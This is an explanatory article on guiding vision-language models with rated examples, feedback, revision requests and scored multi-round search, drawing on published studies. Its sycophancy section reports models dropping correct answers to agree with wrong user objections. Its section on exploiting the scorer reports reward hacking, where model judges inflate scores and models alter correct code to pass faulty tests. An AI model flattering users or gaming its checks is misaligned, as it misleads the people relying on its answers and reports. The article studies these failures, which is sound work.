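In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues questioned how much correct labels matter. As Jiang and colleagues summarise the paper, examples also help by showing which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and what format to follow. Examples can therefore help even if the model learns nothing from which label is paired with which input.

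Later work on images suggests that how much a model uses the content of its examples depends on its size. Wang and colleagues report that shuffling the labels made little difference to small models, which suggests that they hardly used that content. The larger models improved mainly on images where their usual answer was wrong, which format alone wouldn't explain. In a rated example, the score is the label. A model that ignores the score will imitate a caption rated 2 as readily as one rated 5, so bad examples will make its output worse.

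Training chat models to follow instructions may add to the problem, since dos Santos and colleagues found that it can make models rely less on examples. It should also make them better at doing what the prompt says, so the prompt should explain in words that 5 is the best rating and tell the model to follow the captions rated 4 or 5 and avoid the faults of the rest.

### Recognising the failures in the output

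A model that copies only the format of the well-rated examples produces captions that match their length and tone but are no more accurate than before. Swapping the example photographs for unrelated ones can reveal this. If the captions stay the same, the model wasn't using the example photographs.

If a model is following the last example, its answer changes when the examples are reordered. Suppose the last example is a short caption rated 5, and the model writes a short caption. If it writes a long one after a longer, highly rated caption is moved to the end, the order is causing the change. In score prediction, the sign of this problem is a run of predictions close to the last score in the prompt.

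Repeated wording is the easiest problem to spot, because the new caption mentions things from an example's photograph. The caption for a picture of an empty harbour might include a grey cat. It is worse when the closest matching example is a caption rated 2 and the model repeats the phrase the rater disliked. Searching each new caption for runs of four or five words from the prompt catches most of this repetition.

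Jiang and colleagues offer several reasons why these problems are worse with images than with text alone. Inferring a general rule from pictures and words together is harder, so models rely on the form of the answers instead. Pictures also take up so many tokens that a user can't easily include 30 good examples to outweigh one odd one.

They also show where the sensitivity enters the calculation. The output of one attention unit, for a token of the new input, is

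(1 − μ) × (attention to the new input) + μ × (attention to the examples),

where μ is the share of the total attention weight that falls on the examples. Replacing one example changes both μ and the second term, and so shifts the answer. The formula is equally true of text-only models, so it explains why examples have an effect but not why pictures make the effect less stable.

MimIC trains small added components to reproduce the shift that in-context examples cause in a model's hidden states, so the prompt no longer needs examples. With 1,000 training items, Idefics2 reached 69.3% on VQAv2, compared with 66.2% when given eight random examples in the prompt. MimIC leaves the original weights fixed but still requires training, and few individual raters have 1,000 items or a model they can modify.

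### Raw examples or a written rule

The alternative is to work out what the ratings have in common and put that in the prompt. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) does this for text with 20 preference pairs. One language model reads the pairs and proposes rules that would explain the choices. A program merges duplicate rules, checks them against other pairs and ranks them. Another language model then turns the best rules into a prompt.

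Across seven datasets, a judge model preferred answers written under rules from 20 pairs to those from direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 69% of comparisons. DPO trains a model's weights on preference pairs, here about 1,000 of them. The result is impressive for 20 pairs, but the judge had picked the known better answer in only 60% to 70% of test pairs. The results also varied widely. With a different judge, rules from 20 pairs won 93% of comparisons on one dataset, while rules from 30 pairs won 27%. The format of the rules mattered too. On five of the datasets, rules written as a flowing description of a persona won 70% of comparisons on average, while the same kind of rules written as a numbered list won 47%.

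A more direct test is whether the rules help a judge pick the preferred answer in new pairs. Average accuracy over five sets rose from 77.3% to 80.6%, but the whole gain came from the one on secure code, and the average over the other four fell slightly. The method also did poorly on general helpfulness, where people's reasons vary from one request to the next. Krishnan and colleagues accept that a short list of rules can't capture such preferences.

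The main comparison is with DPO, so it doesn't show how the 20 raw pairs would have done in the prompt. For pictures, there are still strong practical reasons to use a rule. A paragraph of rules replaces tens of thousands of image tokens, contains no old caption to copy, and lets the rater see what the model has concluded. If the draft rule is "never mention moods", the rater can change it to "leave out moods that the picture does not show". But a rule leaves out whatever the rater can recognise but not put into words. A good compromise is probably to let a model draft the rule from all the ratings, have the rater correct it, and keep three or four rated examples, with their photographs, for the cases that the rule handles badly.

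## Telling the model what is wrong and asking for a revision

Rated examples influence captions the model hasn't written yet, but often a person wants the model to fix a bad caption it has just written. This takes five steps: the model writes a caption, the person judges it, the person tells the model the judgement, the model revises the caption, and someone checks the revision.

Suppose a model is asked what the old man on the quay in a picture is mending, and it answers "a boat". The person could reply only "That's wrong", which leaves the model to find the mistake itself. They could instead give an explanation that shows the model where to look: "Check what is in his hands. It is made of knotted cord." Or they could give the correct answer, "a net", which the model then only has to copy.

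The photograph should stay in the conversation because the model needs it to write the revision. If the output is a whole caption, the request should also list what to keep, or the model may correct the part about the net but leave out the cat. The revised caption should then be checked for both the correction and the details to keep.

A person should do the checking. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* examined pairs of text revisions by Gemini 3 Flash in which the one written with feedback had fixed the problem and the one written without it had not. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, preferred the fixed version in only 54.6% of cases when the researchers had planted the errors, and in 34% when the complaints came from real users. (It could also declare a tie.)

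### Ten open models and a simulated person

*InterFeedback* (Zhao, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback with and without explanations on ten open vision-language models of about 4 to 9 billion parameters. A stronger model, such as GPT-4o, gave the feedback in place of a person.

GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so the team kept only questions that the tested model had got wrong and GPT-4o had got right. The filter was severe. Of the 3,940 items they used from MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, Qwen2-VL got 3,052 wrong, but only 295 remained for the test. Each model then had one more attempt, after either a bare signal or the same signal with an explanation. The team repeated this with two other models giving the feedback. These are the correction rates on MathVerse for two of the three:

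| Model | GPT-4o: explanation | GPT-4o: bare signal | Gemini 1.5 Flash: explanation | Gemini 1.5 Flash: bare signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 36.2% | 18.0% | 29.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL2-8B | 49.6% | 41.2% | 48.8% | 44.4% |
| Molmo-7B | 55.1% | 52.0% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| MiniCPM-V | 28.4% | 20.3% | 16.6% | 25.4% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 38.6% | 28.2% | 30.1% | 29.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 36.1% | 33.7% | 31.3% | 33.7% |
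| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.2% | 14.3% | 18.0% | 14.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 41.0% | 35.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Fuyu-8B | 24.1% | 19.8% | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.8% | 72.2% | 41.9% | 44.9% |

GPT-4o's explanations worked better than the bare signal for nine of the ten models, and LLaVA-OneVision corrected twice as many errors with them. Qwen2-VL did better with the bare signal (72.2% against 66.8%), but the gap is only about 16 questions and could be chance.

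Explanations from Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse than a bare signal for four of the ten models. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to low-quality feedback, which makes sense, since a bad hint can mislead a model while "wrong" is at least true. But a weak feedback model can't fully explain the result, because explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, did worse than the bare signal for five of the ten. On MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, Claude's explanations did better than the bare signal for all ten. Whether an explanation helps therefore seems to depend on the questions and the model receiving it, as well as on the model writing it.

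The columns for GPT-4o and Gemini aren't directly comparable because each feedback model's filter lets through a different set of questions. Qwen2-VL's correction rate after a bare "wrong" drops from 72.2% to 44.9% when Gemini replaces GPT-4o. That feedback carries the same information from either model, so only the difference in questions can explain the drop.

### What blind guessing would correct

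Telling a model that its answer to a multiple-choice question is wrong rules out one option. If feedback has ruled out *j* of *k* options, a blind guess among the rest is right with probability 1/(*k* − *j*). With four options, guessing corrects 33% of errors after one option is ruled out and 50% after two. After three, only the right answer is left. On a yes-or-no question, telling the model once that it is wrong is enough to reveal the right answer.

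A correction rate of 40% is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. On the four-option MMMU-Pro questions that passed GPT-4o's filter, five of the ten models corrected less than a third of their errors after being told only that they were wrong, and Fuyu-8B corrected just 8.7%. Picking at random from the other three options would have corrected about a third, so these five models were probably often repeating the answer they had just given.

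Molmo had the best rate, 48.9%. Suppose it really solved a share *s* of the questions on the second attempt and guessed blindly on the rest. Then 0.489 = *s* + (1 − *s*)/3, which gives *s* ≈ 0.23. On that assumption, it worked out fewer than a quarter of the answers. (Some MathVerse questions have no options to choose from, so the baseline there is lower.)

### 120 tasks with a human giving the feedback

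Zhao and colleagues also tested four commercial models, all long since replaced, with human feedback on 120 tasks. These were 80 visual logic puzzles and ten tasks each from MathVerse, MMMU-Pro, text-only maths and coding. One trained user, who understood all the questions, gave a short hint in the first round, a longer explanation in the second, and feedback that included the right answer in the third.

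The correction columns in this table show shares of each model's initial errors. The last row shows the result of guessing blindly among four options without repeating a rejected one.

| Model | Right before feedback | Corrected in round 1 | Corrected in round 2 | Corrected in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.3% | 41.9% | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 46.7% | 39.1% | 18.8% | 42.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.3% | 37.1% | 30.6% | 32.3% |
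| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.5% | 37.0% | 19.8% | 43.2% |
| Blind guessing | 25.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Before any feedback, o1 solved 56 of 120 tasks, or 46.7%. One round of feedback corrected 25 of its 64 errors, the 39.1% in the table, and raised its total to 81 tasks, or 67.5%. The second round added 12 more. The third round shouldn't count, because the person revealed the answer. The paper's abstract is easy to misread on this point. It describes o1 as struggling to use human feedback, "achieving an average score of less than 50%", and the conclusion presents this as a rate of correction, but the figure matches o1's accuracy before feedback.

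o1 did better than the abstract suggests, but worse than guessing. Over the first two rounds, blind guessing would correct two thirds of the errors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each corrected about 68%, o1 58% and Gemini 57%. In the second round, with two options ruled out, a blind guess would have corrected half of the remaining errors, but o1 corrected 12 of its 39, or 31%.

The comparison is rough because not every task had four options, and the hints may have helped on some tasks. But the totals give no evidence that the models understood what the person told them, and Zhao and colleagues also suspected that they didn't. When they ran o1 twice on one puzzle, it began with a different wrong letter each time, and they describe its later answers as guessing by elimination.

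### What a good explanation adds

A fairer measure of revision also counts the right answers it makes wrong. In *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected 1,645 answers to questions about images, each with a few steps of reasoning. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Three annotators marked every step and the final answer as right or wrong, and explained each wrong step. The team then gave models the answers with these critiques and asked for corrections. They scored the results by correction gain, which is the share of wrong answers corrected minus the share of right answers made wrong.

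GPT-4o had a correction gain of 76.2 points with human critiques and 28.8 with critiques it wrote itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed a similar pattern (78.0 and 24.9). With its own critiques, the small model DeepSeek-VL spoiled more answers than it repaired, for a gain of −17.9. The models evidently had more trouble finding faults than fixing them, so a person who can point out the fault does the harder part of the revision.

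The 76.2 figure overstates how much the explanations help, though. The human critique includes a verdict on the final answer, which is enough to correct a wrong answer on VISCO's yes-or-no questions. On any question, the model can also use the verdict to see which answers to leave alone. Comparing critiques with more and less detail gives better evidence. Adding verdicts and explanations for each step consistently raised the gain when people wrote the critiques, but when models wrote them, the extra detail sometimes lowered it, much as in InterFeedback.

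Wu and colleagues found that models are especially bad at noticing when an answer misdescribes the picture. They also tend to approve whatever they are asked to judge. LLaVA-1.6-34B, for example, marked only 5.7% of its inputs as incorrect. The team's method, LOOKBACK, turns each claim in the reasoning into a short question, has the model answer it from the image, and then asks for a critique. This raised GPT-4o's gain from 28.8 to 34.9 and Gemini's from 24.9 to 36.4, still less than half of what human critiques achieved. Anyone can do the same in a conversation by asking a specific question such as "What is in the man's hands?", which directs the model back to the photograph in a way that "Are you sure?" may not.

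Repeating the feedback helps less and less. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds on text-only problems. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback using the correct answer and, where available, a worked solution. A filter then hid the final answer. On hard problems, this feedback worked much better than only telling the model it was wrong. After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on a set of competition maths problems, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that it was wrong.

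But all the models stopped improving before they reached the accuracy that the feedback should have allowed, and most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. On multiple-choice questions, they often kept returning to one or two options that they had already been told were wrong. With four options, a model that never repeated an answer would have to be right by the third retry. The team had another model classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved in its extended-thinking mode. That model attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the dataset, to a failure to use clear feedback. Neither high confidence in the first answer nor familiarity with the subject explained the failures.

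Generating 25 new answers and discarding any that had already failed did help, although it didn't close the gap either. In an ordinary conversation, the nearest equivalent is to list the rejected answers and tell the model not to use them again. After two or three failed rounds, it's probably quicker to supply the correction.

Newer models need less help of this kind. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal*, Gemini 3 Flash repaired errors planted in a text 95.6% of the time with feedback and 86.3% without. The much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. On complaints from real conversations, which are harder to satisfy, Gemini's rates were 89% and 70%. Feedback helped most when the model couldn't find the fault unaided. That may happen more often with images, since the models tested in VISCO were poor at noticing visual mistakes, but there seems to be no comparable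 image test on models this recent.

### Feedback as a rewritten caption

It's often easier to correct a caption than to describe what is wrong with it. In *Improving Image Captioning by Mimicking Human Reformulation Feedback at Inference-time*, Berger, Abend and colleagues (2025) asked people to correct model-written captions with as few changes as possible, then trained a second model to imitate those corrections. At inference, the captioning model writes a caption and the second model rewrites it. The captioning model stays frozen, and new images need no human feedback.

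Rewriting helped more when the original captions were poor. Three evaluators compared original and rewritten captions blind for four weak captioning models, and by majority vote the rewritten caption was better overall in 76% of cases. Rewriting made little difference for BLIP, a stronger model. Its CIDEr score on the COCO photographs fell by about 3%, while another measure rose by about 2%. All five models are now old, and a current model's captions would probably need even less fixing.

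The rewrites also show that people object mostly to what captions leave out. In a sample of 100 changed captions, 73 rewrites added something and only six removed something. A rating form that only has raters mark errors in the caption would not record these omissions.

The method needs a few thousand rewrites and a round of training, which is too much for most individuals. Putting a handful of original and rewritten captions in the prompt instead seems worth trying. Berger and colleagues didn't test that, and the model might copy details from those rewrites into captions for new pictures.

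### When the model gives up a right answer

When a person's feedback is wrong, a model may drop a correct answer to agree with them. Researchers call this sycophancy. *PENDULUM* (2025), a sycophancy benchmark for multimodal models, describes it as a model generating text that contradicts the visual evidence in order to agree with the user.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, measured it in five recent models. The questions involved clocks, pathology slides, maths figures and photographs that invite stereotypes. The team kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly. In the setting closest to ordinary feedback, the user replied to the right answer by proposing a wrong one and asked the model to reconsider. Some replies simply stated the wrong answer. Others presented it as a belief, or added confidence, a claim to authority or the agreement of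 other people. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer:

| Model | Plain statement | Expressed confidence | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 68.1% | 23.9% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 42.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 9.1% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 58.4% | 42.1% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 31.3% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

None of these is its maker's strongest model today, but they are recent enough to show that the problem hasn't gone away. Oddly, a plain statement did more damage than a confident one, perhaps because the models treat overt confidence as a warning sign and a plain statement as information. This matters for feedback because most people would write a correction as a plain statement, such as "It's a boat."

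The models' reasoning changed along with their answers. When Islam and colleagues restored a model's original reasoning on the maths figures and let it answer again, 79.2% of the spoiled answers became right. A user who doubts a revision can do something similar by asking the question again in a new conversation, with the photograph but without the objection.

Text-only work suggests that training is one source of the problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Before being trained as assistants, the models seldom dropped an answer because the user objected, but all of them did so afterwards. When the objection named an alternative, most gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, so whether a model changes its answer is a poor guide to how sure it was.

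A wrong claim can mislead a model more when it comes with reasons. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), wrong suggestions lowered every model's accuracy on probability problems, and some of the strongest models did especially badly when another model had written a justification for the error. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when the user and an apparently reliable source disagree, models side with the source more often.

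How much harm this does depends on how often the person is wrong. Let *q* be the share of objections that are justified, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *l* the share of right answers that it gives up. Feedback raises accuracy only if *q* × *c* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *l*. With *c* at 40% and *l* at 50%, more than about 56% of the objections must be justified. If 90% are justified, every 100 objections correct 36 answers and spoil 5. An expert rating mechanical parts can therefore mostly ignore the problem, while someone who is only half sure should ask the model a neutral question about the picture before telling it what they believe.

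### When feedback spreads to other requests

Good feedback can also cause problems later in the conversation. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied this in text with Mistral-7B, a small open model now long out of date. They collected 100 pieces of feedback that should apply only in some situations, such as a request to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. They tested the model on requests where the feedback applied and on others where it didn't, including closely related ones such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for processing language.

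When the feedback was included in the prompt, the model followed it well where it applied, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 0 means no change from its original behaviour and 1 means much closer to the feedback. But its behaviour also shifted by 0.50 where the feedback was irrelevant, even though the prompt told it to apply the feedback selectively. Asking the model to reason first about whether the feedback applied cut this unwanted shift to 0.25, but also cut the intended shift from 0.68 to 0.40.

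The team's own method, C3PO, changes the model's weights. GPT-4 writes example requests inside and just outside the scope of the feedback. Training then pushes the model to follow the feedback on the first group and keep its old answers on the second. This gave 0.56 where the feedback applied and 0.15 where it didn't.

Newer models are probably better at following conditions like these, but it still helps to state in the feedback when it applies. The comment about the fisherman's caption did this by ruling out only moods that the picture does not show. If a comment applies to only one photograph, the simplest solution is to start a new conversation for the next one.

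## Showing the model its scored attempts over many rounds

Asking for a revision fixes one answer. Someone who needs an instruction that works on hundreds of photographs, or a good prompt for an image generator, may want to run a longer search in which the model can look back at everything it has tried and how well each attempt did. The loop goes like this:

1. The model writes several candidates.
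2. A person or a program scores each one.
3. The user adds the candidates and their scores to a history.
4. The model receives the history, or its best and worst entries, and writes new candidates that should score higher.
5. The user repeats steps 2 to 4 until a stopping rule applies, then keeps the best candidate from any round.

It's best to fix the stopping rule in advance, for example "stop when a round raises the best score by less than half a point, or after five rounds". Otherwise it's tempting to go on until a lucky score turns up.

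### An invented run of three rounds

Suppose the person who disliked "A happy fisherman" wants an instruction that produces plain captions. They choose five photographs. For each candidate instruction, a model captions all five, the person rates each caption from 1 to 10, and the average is the instruction's score.

| Round | Instruction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe the picture. | 4.2 |
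| 1 | Describe the picture in one sentence. | 5.4 |
| 1 | Write a warm, engaging caption. | 2.6 |
| 2 | Say in one plain sentence who is doing what. | 6.8 |
| 2 | Name the people, objects and place in one sentence. | 6.2 |
| 2 | Say what is happening in five words. | 3.8 |
| 3 | Say in one plain sentence who is doing what, and where. | 7.0 |
| 3 | Say in one plain sentence who is doing what. Mention any animals. | 6.8 |
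| 3 | Say in one plain sentence what the main person is doing. | 6.4 |

After the first round, the scores shown to the model indicate that asking for one sentence worked better than an open request and that asking for warmth worked badly. The five-word instruction then shows that captions can be too short. The third round raises the best score only from 6.8 to 7.0, so the search stops. By then the person has marked 45 captions.

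The winning score of 7.0 is probably a little too high, because the highest of nine scores on the same five photographs is partly due to luck. The person should test the winner on held-out photographs before relying on it.

### When a program gives the scores

Most of the research uses a program as the scorer, because a person would get tired. In *Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Vision-Language Models* (2024), Liu, Yu and colleagues searched for text templates for CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. To classify a photograph, a program puts each category's name into a template, producing texts such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the text that matches best. The team scored each template by its accuracy on one labelled image per category, then showed GPT-3.5 the 15 best and 15 worst templates and asked for a better one.

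When GPT-3.5 received both the best and worst templates, average accuracy on test images from 11 datasets reached 61.1%, compared with 56.0% for the best template in the random starting pool and 58.8% for templates written by hand at OpenAI. With only the 30 best templates, accuracy was 60.1%, so adding the worst ones gained one point, and the search also needed fewer attempts to get there. But the full search could try 10,000 new templates on one training set, far more than any person would score.

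In *IPO*, Du, Sun and Snoek (2024) worked on the same problem with a longer record of past attempts. At each step, GPT-3.5 Turbo saw the 20 most accurate prompts so far, with their accuracy and loss (a finer measure of error), and wrote five more. The search ended after 100 steps, or earlier if the model could no longer improve the scores. With one labelled image per category, the chosen prompts scored 77.0% on categories not used in the scoring, against 74.2% for CLIP's standard prompt.

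In the online game behind Vodrahalli and Zou's *ArtWhisperer* (2023), players try to recreate a target picture by writing prompts for an image generator. After each attempt they see the new picture and an automatically computed score from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the target. The score is a rough guide to people's own ratings, with a correlation of about 0.58.

The researchers also had GPT-4 play, with up to 20 attempts per picture. It did better when shown the generated picture than with no feedback, and better still when also shown the score. Asking it to reason step by step about the differences before revising made the results worse than giving the picture and score alone. This difference appeared after three prompts, and Vodrahalli and Zou suspect that the extra text in the context caused it. Current models probably handle long conversations better, so the feedback is worth testing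 both with and without the reasoning step.

### When a model judges its own drafts

*Idea2Img* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images, to do the scoring. The model turned a user's idea into several prompts for an image generator, compared the resulting drafts, picked the best and wrote down what was wrong with it. It then revised the prompts using all its earlier picks and criticisms, for at most three rounds.

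People were involved only at the end, when they chose among three pictures for each of 104 ideas. With the image generator SDXL, they preferred the picture from the full loop in 56.7% of cases, the one from GPT-4V's first round in 29.8%, and the one from a simple human-written prompt in 13.5%. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, the full loop beat the first round by only 48.1% to 43.3%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the weaker generators couldn't follow the improved prompts.

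Liu and colleagues ran a similar three-round loop with GPT-4V and the image generator DALL-E 3. Two people rated from 1 to 5 how closely the pictures matched the request. The average rating rose from 2.62 to 3.56, while the average for two designers revising by hand rose from 2.28 to 2.86. In both studies, people liked the results, but no one steered the loop, and all the models are now old.

### When people choose between videos

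The best evidence on people as scorers comes from robotics. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function is the code that calculates that reward, for instance by adding points for forward speed. Writing a reward function by hand for "jump like a human" is hard. The usual solution, which Christiano and colleagues used, is to train a reward model from scratch on people's comparisons.

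*ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the reward function. In each round, the model writes six reward functions, and a separate program trains a simulated robot with each one and makes a video of it. A person picks the best and worst videos. The model then receives the code behind those two, along with records of how each part of the reward changed during training, but not the videos, and writes six more functions. In one typical running task, the early functions mostly rewarded speed, and later ones added terms for staying upright and moving smoothly.

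Picking the best of six videos takes five pairwise comparisons, and picking the worst of the rest takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45, and choosing among the five winners takes four more, bringing the total to 49. The main experiment replaced the person with a program that picked the videos by the task's true score, which the language model (GPT-4) never saw. Yu and colleagues compared the results with three ordinary preference-based methods, which got between 49 and 15,000 comparisons. They then repeated five of the nine tasks with people choosing the videos.

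The table shows those five tasks. Higher is better, and the columns for ordinary learning give the best of the three methods.

| Task | Ordinary, 49 comparisons | Ordinary, 15,000 comparisons | Language model, no feedback | ICPL, program choosing | ICPL, people choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.901 | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
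| Humanoid | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| ShadowHand | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| AllegroHand | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

The paper's main claim is that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than ordinary preference-based learning. That looks right, but the fourth column of the table shows that feedback accounts for only part of the improvement. In that column, GPT-4 wrote 30 reward functions without feedback, and the best of them beat ordinary learning with 15,000 comparisons on every task. GPT-4 had a description of the task, the simulator's code and a lot of prior knowledge about how robots should move. Feedback accounted for most of ICPL's lead only on Ant.

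When people do the choosing, the gain over no feedback averages 18% across the five tasks (the paper prints 18.4%). More than half of that comes from Quadcopter, and the other four tasks average just under 9%. Even these gains may overstate the effect of feedback. The people worked with GPT-4o, but the no-feedback scores come from the main experiment, which used GPT-4, so the newer model may explain some of the difference. Every score is also the best of five runs, and the runs varied a lot.

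Eureka, an earlier method that gives the language model the true scores, did about as well as ICPL did when a program chose the best and worst attempts. In that setting, knowing which attempts were best and worst was roughly as useful as having exact scores. The worst examples helped less than in the CLIP study. When the training records were already left out of the prompt, also removing the bad reward function lowered the score on three tasks, raised it on four and made no difference on two.

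The jump is the most convincing case for using people. *ICPL* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes it in full. Most candidates made the robot lift one leg and push off with the other, which would pass any automated check that only tests whether the robot leaves the ground. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose a candidate whose movement looked like an attempt to jump with both legs, although the robot never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before take-off.

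Twenty other people compared the result with the best video from runs without feedback, and 17 preferred the one the volunteer steered. But they apparently all saw the same two videos, and only two volunteers worked on the jump, so we don't know how often another person would succeed. Volunteers also had to wait several hours each round while the robots trained. With captions or generated pictures, the wait would be seconds or minutes.

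### Small variations and full contexts

A loop that always builds on its best attempt can get stuck making tiny changes to it. Human players of *ArtWhisperer* also mostly edited their own earlier prompts, even when those were doing badly, and a new prompt raised the score only 48.6% of the time. In the jump task, the one-legged candidates hardly improved in later rounds, so the rest of the search would have been wasted if the scorer had picked them early.

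The usual remedy is to restart the search from a different starting point. Liu and colleagues restarted theirs from 20 different sets of random templates and made 50 fresh attempts from each. That is too many for a person to run, but a person can ask for at least one candidate per round that differs sharply from everything in the history. In the caption run above, all three instructions in the last round were variations on "one plain sentence", a sign that the search had narrowed.

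The history also grows with every round. When Du and colleagues used 16 training images per category, they had to leave out the image descriptions because the text no longer fit into GPT-3.5's input. Current context windows are much larger, but 20 rounds of four drafts, at 1,296 tokens per picture, still take about 104,000 tokens. Keeping only the chosen draft from each round, as *Idea2Img* does, cuts that to about 26,000. For text prompts, a short list of the best and worst attempts with their scores is probably enough.

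### Exploiting the scorer

A more serious problem is that the score can go up while the output gets worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without any training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) documented it with college application essays. Over five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 scored an essay and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Human annotators with a background in the humanities scored the same essays by the same criteria, without knowing what had come before.

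The model judge's scores climbed well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. A second model judge that saw one essay at a time, with no history, gave scores close to the humans'. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. The shared history therefore seems to have caused a large part of the gap, beyond the known biases of model graders. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and the human annotators found that its essays were still improving in the later rounds.

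Newer models still have this problem. When *COBALT* (2026) gave models faulty test cases for programs they were writing, even the latest models often changed correct code to satisfy a wrong test. Training on examples with faulty tests reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

With images, the scorer may reward things that nobody wants. One of the winning prompts in *IPO*, for a set of satellite photographs, asks for an analysis of "vehicles", although the categories are types of land such as forest and river. This is harmless if the user only wants accurate classification. But if a program scores captions by how many objects they mention, the loop will probably produce captions that list every object in the image, however minor.

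The simplest protection for captions and pictures is to use a scorer that can't see the history and to have a person compare an early candidate with the latest one every few rounds, without knowing which is which. If the person prefers the early one, the score has stopped measuring what they want, and further rounds will make the results worse.

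## How well a model learns one person's judgements from examples

A search guided by human ratings needs someone to rate every candidate, and people get tired. If a frozen model could predict a person's ratings from a few examples, it could do most of the rating while the person checked it occasionally.

Ratings of how good a picture looks are a good test of how well a model learns one person's judgements, because people disagree about them and researchers have plenty of them. Learning someone's taste is probably also harder than correcting a caption, since a caption can be checked against the photograph, but no fact in the photograph explains why one person loves a misty harbour and another finds it dull.

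### Ten ratings in the prompt

In *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) tested how well models learn one person's ratings from examples. They picked 200 people at random from PARA, a collection of photographs rated from 1 to 5, and 200 from LAPIS, a collection of artworks. For each person, they held out 50 images and used 10 or 100 others as examples. They compared four ways of predicting the held-out ratings, using five open models of 2 to 12 billion parameters.

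In the simplest method, the model rated the picture from 1 to 5 without seeing any of the person's ratings, so its prediction was the same for everybody. In few-shot prompting, the model received 10 pictures with the person's ratings and predicted the person's rating of a new one. Fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights on the person's ratings.

The fourth method was a linear fit. As a model processes a picture, each layer produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. Ryu and Yanaka averaged the hidden states of the text tokens at one of the middle layers and gave each number in the result a weight, so that the weighted sum came close to the person's rating. They chose the weights by ridge regression, which minimises

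(sum of squared errors) + α × (sum of squared weights).

The second term discourages large weights, which would otherwise fit the quirks of a handful of ratings. The vision-language model itself stays frozen.

The table shows the average Spearman correlation on photographs. Ryu and Yanaka calculated the correlation separately for each person, because pooling everyone's ratings can raise a method's score just for learning who rates generously.

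| Method | Ratings | Qwen3-VL 2B | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking without ratings | 0 | 0.504 | 0.570 | 0.528 | 0.462 | 0.493 |
| Few-shot prompt | 10 | 0.319 | 0.197 | 0.372 | 0.241 | 0.407 |
| LoRA | 10 | 0.476 | 0.581 | 0.567 | 0.503 | 0.542 |
| Linear fit | 10 | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.389 |
| LoRA | 100 | 0.487 | 0.578 | 0.568 | 0.489 | 0.524 |
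| Linear fit | 100 | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.594 |

All five models did worse with ten ratings in the prompt than with none. When Ryu and Yanaka put 100 ratings in Gemma 3 4B's prompt, the correlation rose only from 0.241 to 0.254.

With ten ratings, the linear fit also did worse than asking the model to rate pictures without giving it any ratings. The fit has to set a very large number of weights from ten scores. It also has to learn from those scores what almost anyone finds attractive, which the model's direct ratings already reflect fairly well. With 100 ratings, the linear fit was the best of the four methods for every model.

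Even with 100 of a person's ratings, the model learned little about that person's taste. Most people in PARA have similar taste in photographs, and when Ryu and Yanaka replaced the person's ratings with average ratings of the same photographs, the correlations fell only slightly, from 0.591–0.611 to 0.584–0.603.

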